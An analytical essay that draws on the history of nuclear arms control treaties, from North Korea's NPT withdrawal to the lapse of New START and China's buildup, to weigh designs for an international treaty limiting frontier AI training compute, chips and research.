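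None of these treaties provides for suspension, in which a member stops carrying out its obligations but does not leave. However, general treaty law, set out in the Vienna Convention of 1969, allows a government to suspend a treaty if another member commits a "material breach", meaning a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The United States used that argument against Russia in 2019, and in 2023 it called Russia's suspension of New START unlawful.

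### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, partly because the Soviet Union had offered it power reactors on that condition. It was already building a small reactor of its own at Yongbyon and would soon start building a plant there to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. Article IV of the treaty protects peaceful nuclear technology, so both were legal as long as North Korea accepted inspections, but it delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992.

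North Korea then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from the separation. North Korea responded in March by giving three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

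Under a deal with Washington in October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and the separation plant in return for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. Inspectors watched over about 8,000 spent fuel rods for the next eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea broke the seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

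Many governments rejected that argument, and NPT members have never formally agreed on North Korea's status. The dispute made little practical difference, because a full three months' notice would have ended in April 2003. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council took no action against the withdrawal. It imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006. By then North Korea had extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, enough for about five bombs.

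The treaty gave North Korea more legal cover than technology, since North Korea had built the key plants itself, with earlier Soviet training and a Soviet research reactor. But Article X does not deal with what a departing member has built or acquired under Article IV. The Security Council tried to fill part of this gap in 2009, though its measures would not have removed the 8,000 rods from Yongbyon. It declared that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, and encouraged exporters to demand the return of their equipment when a buyer withdraws.

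### The end of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but it did not ban the same missiles on ships or aircraft. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile in the prohibited range, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729.

In 2018, American intelligence officials described how they thought Russia had developed the banned missile. The treaty allowed a country to test sea-based and air-based missiles from a fixed launcher on land. They said Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher over a shorter distance. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

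Russia said the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés the launcher and a missile canister, but this could not prove the missile's range. Russia's most serious countercharge was that the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the United States denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could send inspectors to check.

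China's missiles gave the United States another reason to leave. China had never joined the treaty, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate it if China were a member. When Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that he intended to withdraw, he mentioned China as well as Russia. The Obama administration had also accused Russia of violating the treaty but stayed in it, which suggests that the violation alone was not enough to make the United States leave. But the accusation was more than a pretext, since America's NATO allies also concluded that Russia had broken the treaty.

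In early February 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations the next day. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a Tomahawk from a ground launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test lends some support to the Russian complaint, but it doesn't show that the Romanian site could have launched one.

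Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, and dropped the promise in August 2025. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia has since deployed a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, to Belarus. Russia has fired the conventional version at Ukraine.

### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, six years before the treaty's limits ended. The United States and Russia agreed to halt them, along with meetings of the treaty's joint commission, when the pandemic began. According to NTI, the United States tried to restart both in the second half of 2022, and Russia refused. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine and "other hostile actions of the west".

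Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but it stopped sending data about its forces. A senior Russian diplomat said the halt included notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). However, the Council on Foreign Relations describes the two countries as still exchanging notices of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded to the halt by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

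Suspension probably suited Russia better than withdrawal because the United States still regarded itself as bound by the ceilings, while Russia no longer had to admit inspectors. Suspension also gave Moscow something to bargain with. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Putin wanted an end to American support for Ukraine before Russia would return, and wanted Britain and France included in any arms control talks. The State Department later said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

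The treaty could be extended only once, and the two governments extended it in 2021. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, noted this at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva (DiNanno (2026), in *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*). Legally binding limits therefore could not continue past 5 February 2026 without a new agreement.

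In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", but in January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." Axios reported last-minute talks about continuing to observe the limits, but neither president approved an arrangement. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the treaty lapsed without an American reply. According to the German broadcaster DW, Trump posted hours later that the treaty had been "badly negotiated" and was being "grossly violated", and called for a new and better one.

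Putin's idea had a good precedent. When SALT I expired in 1977, Washington and Moscow each said they would keep observing it while they negotiated SALT II. They then observed most of SALT II informally until 1986, though it never took effect. But neither agreement depended on inspectors. Without inspectors, the United States could not have confirmed that Russia was keeping to 1,550 warheads, and the offer did not cover Russia's non-strategic weapons. Still, a year's restraint would have done little to hold the United States back, because it would need much of that time to expand its missile forces anyway.

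A week after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The United States made no such promise. DiNanno had said on 6 February that the country was ready to expand its forces if the president ordered it to.

Little changed over the following months. In June, Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had told a Moscow conference that he saw some American signals about two-way talks but that no dialogue was under way. In October, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent negotiations and said Russia's offer of a voluntary cap had gone unanswered (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). On 11 November, a summit of the CSTO, Russia's military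 alliance, formally expressed regret that nobody had taken up the proposal (the Russian state agency Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026).

### Putting warheads back

The ceiling on deployed warheads was easy to reverse because both countries had spare warheads and missiles with room for them. Filling all 20 missiles on an American submarine would raise its load from about 90 warheads to 160. Crews could add the extra 70 from storage when the submarine returned to port. Doing this on 12 submarines would add about 840 warheads.

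The Federation of American Scientists gives different timings for each part of the American force:

| Step | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm the bombers | Up to 800, including 300 already at bomber bases | Days or weeks for weapons at the bases |
| Fill submarine missiles | 400–500, or 800–900 at most | Many months |
| Reopen four closed tubes per submarine | Depends on the load | Several months or years |
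| Add warheads to land-based missiles and refill 50 empty silos | Up to 400 | Several years for the silos |

The maximum is 1,700 to 1,800 extra warheads, close to the whole reserve of about 1,930. This ignores the closed tubes and leaves out the 300 weapons at bomber bases, which independent estimates already count as deployed. With the more realistic submarine figure, the maximum falls to between 1,300 and 1,400.

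The pace depends mainly on people and facilities. Submarines have to come in one after another, and specialised crews have to handle every warhead. Replacing the missiles and submarines requires many of the same people and budgets. Kristensen and Korda report that the new land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. Michael Elliott, the former military negotiator, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Pentagon would not want to do anything that competed with this work. Russia has similar difficulties with its new heavy missile, the Sarmat, which is more than eight years behind schedule and has failed most of its test launches.

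Military planners describe the reserve as insurance. If one of the Minuteman missile's two types of warhead proved faulty, crews could install the other. The reserve also protects against a rival breaking out of a treaty. This can make a low limit easier to accept, because a government that can respond within months has less to fear from cheating. But the rival sees that the same warheads could be used to expand the arsenal suddenly, and it has reason to keep its own reserve. A treaty that limited reserves on both sides would reduce that danger, though each government would then depend more on its warhead factories.

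The American debate about using the reserve began before the treaty expired. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended a range of options for a larger force. Pranay Vaddi, a White House official under Joe Biden, said in June 2024 that the country might need more deployed warheads within a few years, but Biden's nuclear strategy that year did not order an increase. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser who co-wrote the model of inspections, doubts that an increase would help. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that Russia and China would probably add weapons too, and then "you're back with the same problem that you started with".

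Neither government now publishes treaty data, so outsiders can't tell reliably whether either has begun to upload.

### China outside the limits

China has never belonged to a treaty that capped its strategic forces. Kristensen and Korda estimate that its stockpile grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. The Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 by 2030, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*.

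The US government argues that it can no longer accept limits that bind only itself and Russia. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. He also complained that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations" (Naharnet's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China*). If the United States and Russia each deployed 1,550 warheads and China deployed 1,000, the United States would face 2,550 warheads with 1,550 of its own.

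The concern is reasonable, but three countries cannot each have at least as many warheads as the other two combined unless all three have none. Schelling's standard, having enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, does not require matching rivals' arsenals, although more Chinese missile silos do give American planners more targets.

The speed of China's nuclear buildup is also easy to exaggerate. Trump said in November that China would catch up "within 10 years", and the Council on Foreign Relations mentions possible parity by 2035. China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by 2030. At that rate it would have roughly 1,500 in 2035, close to the number of strategic warheads the United States deploys today but less than half the American stockpile.

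China justifies staying out of arms talks by pointing to the difference in stockpiles. The American stockpile is six times the size of China's, and the Russian one is seven times the size. On the day New START expired, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China's forces were "by no means at the same level" and that it would not join disarmament talks for the time being. China has long held that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. It also says that it keeps its forces at the minimum it needs, but that is harder to reconcile with a stockpile that has nearly tripled since 2020.

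A smaller arsenal also gives China a military reason for secrecy. Declarations and inspections could help an enemy find its missiles, and China would have fewer left if some were destroyed. Khrushchev was wary of inspectors for the same reason when the Soviet Union was behind. Washington has not said what it would offer in return. The Federation of American Scientists suggests limits on Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, whose space-based parts could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Albertson is less hopeful because, he says, China and Russia have already rejected American offers of restraint on missile defence and other issues they had raised.

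Russia also has a complaint about third countries. Peskov said in October that Russia could not ignore the arsenals of Britain and France, American allies that together hold roughly 500 warheads. Both arsenals may grow. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, and France announced this year that it would add warheads and stop publishing its total.

A three-way treaty could set the same ceiling for everyone. At New START's level this would hardly restrain China, which had perhaps 34 deployed warheads in January 2026 and could add about 1,500. An equal ceiling of 620 on whole stockpiles would hold China where it is, but the United States would have to cut by 83 percent and Russia by 86 percent. Even a much smaller reduction looks difficult. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump described China as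 willing to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. He said giving up that many was "a hard thing" for him to do, though it would still leave an American stockpile of about 1,700, nearly three times China's.

Ratios would let each country keep a different number of warheads. Britain, the United States and Japan tried this in 1922, when they accepted battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its lower share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A ratio based on today's stockpiles would be far more unequal, at about 6:7:1 for the United States, Russia and China, and China would probably object even more strongly. But freezing stockpiles at that ratio would require no immediate cuts, so Washington and Moscow might accept it more easily than parity.

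The remaining option is separate talks, which some experts told the Council on Foreign Relations they prefer. Demanding that China participate could prevent a deal with Moscow. The subjects also differ, since the United States most wants limits on Russia's non-strategic weapons, which far outnumber China's entire arsenal. American officials told the Wall Street Journal in September that they had been talking quietly with China about its growing arsenal and an alleged secret nuclear test in 2020. CNN then reported that China had proposed mutual visits to weapons laboratories, but Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association, according to its *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

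Trump has nevertheless pursued three-way talks. On 19 November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but announced no limits or steps towards them. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a system for communicating in a crisis. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's statement did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia cut first. That may be a sign of flexibility, but one omission is weak evidence. Ryabkov told Interfax the next day that he understood China's position to be unchanged, and that he saw no grounds to expect formal two-way or three-way arms control talks soon.

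If Washington and Moscow agreed on new limits without China, they could borrow the "escalator clause" from the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted further limits that France and Italy did not, so the clause let any of the three build more ships if an outsider's construction threatened its security. A nuclear version could let both sides raise their ceilings once China passed an agreed number of warheads, while keeping inspections and the rest of the treaty. To use it, they would have to agree on how many warheads China has, which China has never disclosed.

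## Whom an AI treaty would bind and what it would count

The nuclear treaties can guide drafters of an AI treaty only if the two technologies pose similar problems, and many specialists doubt that they do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while businesses and consumers use AI for all kinds of work. They also argue that private companies lead AI development and that software is hard to detect and easy to copy. In their view, AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did, and no event like Hiroshima has made governments agree about its danger.

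Hatz replies that much of this research does not depend on the two technologies being alike, because researchers use nuclear history to find concepts, learn what failed and take ambitious proposals seriously. This defence is reasonable but limited. All 43 works in the review use the comparison, so the review cannot show how many researchers considered it and found it useless.

### Which differences matter to a treaty

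The role of private companies matters less than it seems, because treaties bind governments, which then pass laws that bind companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that the US Congress passed such laws for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998 and for the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Lobbying is the harder problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, whether or not the risk has fallen.

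Commercial use is a bigger obstacle. Retiring a stored warhead saves money because it earns nothing, but AI chips earn money for their owners. The same chips can run a customer service program or train a dangerous model. Nuclear power raised a similar problem, which the NPT handled by allowing peaceful use under inspection.

A ceiling on the number of trained models would be pointless because a developer can turn one into a thousand overnight, which nobody can do with a warhead. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Once a developer publishes them, no government can recall every copy. Sastry and colleagues, whose work is included in Hatz's review, note that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

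AI's rapid development makes a treaty harder to negotiate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's warning that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish. By comparison, the START I talks took nine years.

The most serious difference is probably that governments don't agree on the danger of AI, because this affects whether they negotiate at all. Finke has to assume that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

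Even if AI doesn't resemble a bomb, drafters would still face most of the design problems of the nuclear treaties. They would have to decide whether the limits also apply to the leading powers, and they would have to count something inspectors can observe, which may not be what makes AI dangerous. A limit on quantity would encourage developers to improve quality, and a limit on new production would leave the existing stock in place.

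Current proposals differ most in whom they would bind:

| Design | Limit on the leading powers | Who gives up most | Closest nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous AI from rogue actors | No cap, only the threat of sabotage | Countries that have to import chips | NPT |
| US-China limit | The same cap for both | Whichever country is ahead | SALT and START |
| Limit on every developer | The same cap as everyone else | The leading developers | Prohibition treaty, with inspections |

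### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Under *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the United States and China could continue developing AI but would cooperate to keep its most dangerous forms from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Although the paper is not a draft treaty, this part of its strategy works much like the NPT.

The strategy relies on controlling advanced chips, model weights and public AI systems. Chip sellers would need licences that name the buyer, and officials would visit to check that the chips were still there. Software on the chips could report their location and disable them if someone moved them to an unauthorised country. Companies would guard model weights well enough to stop terrorists, though Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a rival superpower is implausible. Companies would also train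 their public systems to refuse help with weapons, and would check the identity of customers who need access to sensitive abilities. The paper also suggests an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear of sabotage to restrain the leading powers, which accept no numerical limit. They call this condition "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. The paper presents this as roughly the present situation, which governments could make more stable through inspections and an understanding, modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, not to fortify data centres.

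China has a fairly strong reason to take part. Neither superpower gains if terrorists obtain a model that can design a virus. Similarly, the United States gained nothing from poorly guarded uranium in Russia, so it paid to secure it. The United States and China would give up some chip sales and the freedom to publish their most dangerous models, but they would keep their advantage over everyone else.

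Countries without advanced AI have less reason to agree to a treaty. Many states without nuclear weapons came to feel cheated by the NPT's bargain. The "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would require the leading AI countries to regulate their own developers and would offer other countries a wide share of AI's benefits.

The sabotage threat also lacks a clear trigger. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage would have to come before the dangerous model existed, based on a guess about what a rival's project would produce. Two governments could easily disagree about which projects justify it, and a mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre could start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

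Hendrycks and colleagues reject a negotiated halt because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They also argue that without verification, each side would continue in secret. The second objection is more serious, and its strength depends on what inspectors could check.

### A limit between the United States and China

A treaty between the two leading AI powers would be the simplest to negotiate, since only two governments would have to agree on a number. Its main weakness is that it would not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". These are rough guesses, but both periods are far shorter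 than in the nuclear case, where China still has only about a sixth as many warheads as the United States more than fifty years after SALT I. An "escalator clause" like the one in the 1930 naval treaty, which let signatories exceed their limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them, might be used almost at once.

Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If a treaty made both countries stop at the same level, the United States would lose its lead, while China would lose only the chance to overtake. China therefore has more reason to sign, unless it expects to win the race.

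A treaty that froze each country at its current level would suit the United States better, but China would probably refuse it. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

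If this is right, Washington would accept an equal cap only if it feared something more than losing its lead, such as nobody being able to control the next generation of models, or China being about to overtake it. SALT I partly supports this, because the United States agreed to freeze launchers only after the Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles.

### A limit on every developer

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would bind every AI developer, including the leaders. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would mainly count training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

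| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Further training of older models | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |

The upper limit is below the compute leading developers used in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. An earlier, shorter draft with the same aim, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

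The MIRI draft sets the same limits for every member but gives the United States and China more power. At first, they are the only members of the executive council, which makes the main decisions. Each can veto the technical body's decisions, and new rules need the consent of both. Other governments may resent this unequal power almost as much as the NPT's unequal duties.

In return, members could own large numbers of AI chips and keep using existing models under supervision. The draft presumes that exporters will refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. It also provides for sanctions and, if those fail, for action to disrupt a dangerous project. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but may not be able to join as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, in which it admits IAEA inspectors without being a member of the NPT.

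The leading developers would give up their main business plan, training ever more capable models. The only adequate reason to sign is a belief that superintelligence would probably, or at least quite possibly, be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will, and they propose reaching the full treaty in stages. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the treaty would be far deeper than SALT I or the Moscow Treaty, so it would need stronger penalties for cheating.

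### What a treaty could count

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they propose limiting the computing used to train it because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. A limit on tested abilities would take effect only after a dangerous model existed, when its developer could already run or copy it.

Test scores would also be hard to write into a treaty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The scale predicts most scores fairly well, but models specialise. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. A government whose companies made models that were good at coding would want negotiators to give coding tests less weight.

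| Unit | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A limit can apply before training starts | More efficient methods, and computing used after training |
| Chips | Physical objects with few manufacturers | What the owner uses them for |
| Tested abilities | Closest to the actual danger | Models that nobody has tested yet |
| Computing used to run models | Covers heavy use of existing models | Dangerous work that needs little computing |

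Training compute tracks what governments care about more closely than launcher counts did. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 percent between training compute and scores on standard tests. But compute, like a launcher count, doesn't directly measure danger, so it can't show how dangerous a particular model is.

Chips would be the easiest to count. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with an unmonitored group of chips could reach the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one.

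The computing used to run a finished model matters because some models give better answers when they use more of it on each question, so a developer who cannot train a larger model may be able to make up part of the difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training can cut running costs about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a laboratory could train with a tenth of the computing, or even less, and compensate by using ten times as much on each answer. That would be too expensive for most customers but not for a government with one important problem to solve.

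A limit on the computing power used to run models would close this gap, but it would mostly restrict ordinary commerce. It is also harder to tell what an existing model is doing than whether someone is training a new one. The MIRI draft therefore monitors large groups of chips but does not limit how much members may use them to run models.

### A fixed cap and more efficient methods

Suppose a treaty capped every training run at 10^26 operations. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then after t years the largest permitted run is worth:

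effective size = 10^26 × g^t

Two commonly cited rates are 3 and 6 times a year. The last two columns show how far the cap would have to fall to keep the effective size constant.

| Years | Worth at 3× a year | Worth at 6× a year | Cap needed at 3× | Cap needed at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 times as much | 6 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
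| 3 | 27 times | 216 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Putting multiple warheads on each missile had a similar effect on the launcher limits of SALT I. The United States slightly more than quadrupled its missile warheads in the ten years to 1979 without adding a launcher. At a growth rate of threefold a year, AI developers would make an equal gain in 16 months.

The comparison exaggerates the problem in one way, because three warheads can destroy three targets but a model trained with three times the effective computing is not three times as capable. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of computing. By their central estimate, a 27-fold gain adds about 0.55 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or one year of recent progress at the frontier. A 216-fold gain adds about 0.9 points, or some 20 months of progress. So a fixed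 cap would not stop AI from improving, as Finke also points out, but it might slow progress to between a third and somewhat over half of its recent pace.

The cap would still have a substantial effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, or about 125-fold over three years, and the cap would prevent all of that growth.

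### How uncertain the rates are

The same safety report puts efficiency gains at roughly 2 to 6 times a year, or 8 to 216 times over three years. The estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, is that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years that is a gain of about 20 times, with a range of 6 to 256.

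Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, within a range of 1 to 50 times. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. They had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. Two imply a fourfold or fivefold gain a year, and the third implies a twentyfold gain. The researchers distrust the third result but found no good reason to exclude it.

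The agreement between some of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher and colleagues and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) both use a figure of 3 times a year from the same 2024 study. That study's lead author also led the newer work.

Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these add another factor of 3 a year. Multiplying the two factors of 3 gives a 9-fold gain a year, or 729-fold over three years. The 6-fold estimate probably includes some of these gains already, because the newest models in its data had been through this later training.

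Algorithmic progress may not be steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the move to the transformer design that modern language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains were much larger for large training runs than for small ones. If progress comes in rare jumps, a treaty organisation could see little change for several years and then find its cap badly out of date within months.

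A cap on computing could change how fast AI methods improve. Developers who aren't allowed to use more computing have a stronger reason to look for better methods, much as the Soviet Union may have turned from adding launchers to adding warheads after a 1972 agreement limited launchers. But a ban on very large training runs could also make it harder to discover methods that only help at that scale.

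### Lowering the threshold

One remedy is to let the treaty's limits change. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, so either the United States or China could block a permanent reduction. Inspectors would also see the training methods and finished models in the monitored range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, which would help them estimate how fast efficiency was improving.

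A schedule for lowering the cap, written into the treaty, would avoid the veto. START I lowered its warhead ceiling this way, in three steps over seven years. But an AI schedule would have to predict how fast efficiency would improve. If the cap fell by a factor of 3 a year and efficiency improved by a factor of 6, the largest permitted run after three years would be equivalent to 8 times the original cap. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would be equivalent to less than a third of that cap.

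The chip threshold would have to fall as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would need two years for a run of 10^24 operations today. If training efficiency tripled each year, then in three years the same chips could get the same result in 27 days, and keeping the original protection would mean monitoring single chips.

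Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, because limiting only computing would let AI advance through better methods. The nuclear equivalent would have been a ban on putting multiple warheads on one missile. Their draft covers research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and designing more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. They consider restricting research normally a bad idea but see no alternative. A ban might be enforceable because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills. Even so, governments and scientists would find this part of the draft the hardest to accept.

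### Models and chips that already exist

A limit on new training doesn't restrict the use of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running these models, so their draft limits only further training.

The same rule gives the treaty a hidden cut-off date, like the NPT's 1 January 1967. A company that had trained a model with 10^26 operations before the treaty took effect could keep using it, while a newcomer could never train with more than a hundredth of that. Every member would have the same duties from then on, but the early developers would keep an advantage that the treaty prevented others from matching. Developers would also have a strong incentive to finish their largest runs during the negotiations. Giving other members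 access to the older models would reduce the unfairness but spread whatever dangers those models pose.

Chips pose the same problem as reserve warheads. The MIRI draft would let existing chips keep running older models if members declared every large group of chips and moved them to monitored facilities within 120 days. Factories could keep making chips, but the executive council could limit the yearly total.

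The largest data centres have more than 100,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about three hours and 10^26 in 12 days. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore complete a prohibited training run much sooner than the United States could reload its submarine missiles with stored warheads, which would take many months. Training would take longer if the treaty had limited the connections between chips, because it needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

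Destroying the chips and closing the factories would give the other members far more warning, perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the useful work that chips do. Washington and Moscow likewise kept reserve warheads as insurance, but the reason for keeping chips is better, since warheads in storage do no useful work. An AI treaty that left the chips intact would also depend much more on inspectors noticing a violation quickly.

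### Agreeing on limits before the danger exists

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop before anyone has trained a model that is dangerous to run. Once such a model exists, a treaty would have to control how models are used as well as trained, which would need much more intrusive monitoring. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. Governments signing a treaty now would have to check whether that is still true, because if it is not, a limit on training alone would come too late. Waiting would also let more countries acquire chips and give governments time to build secret data centres.

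Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument. In it, the organisers of a new initiative call on governments, companies and security experts to shape AI together before decisions made now limit their options.

There are precedents for early limits. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people, and the ABM Treaty barred nationwide missile defences before either superpower had built one. But blinding lasers promised no decisive military advantage, and the ABM Treaty allowed the United States almost as much missile defence as Congress would fund. Advanced AI promises large economic and military gains, so states that accepted an early limit on it would give up more.

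Another difficulty with early limits is that governments do not know exactly what they would be giving up. Fujimoto and Benz, who write about military AI, note that governments are still working out how they want to use it, and conclude that the time for arms control may not have come. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, such as openness about military AI research, which reduce risk without setting limits. Such measures would be easier to agree on, but they would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the meantime.

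The history of multiple warheads is a reason to act early. When Kissinger advised against banning them in 1969, no Minuteman missile on alert carried them. START II, signed 24 years later, would have removed them from land-based missiles, but it never took effect.

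## Inspecting an AI treaty and leaving it

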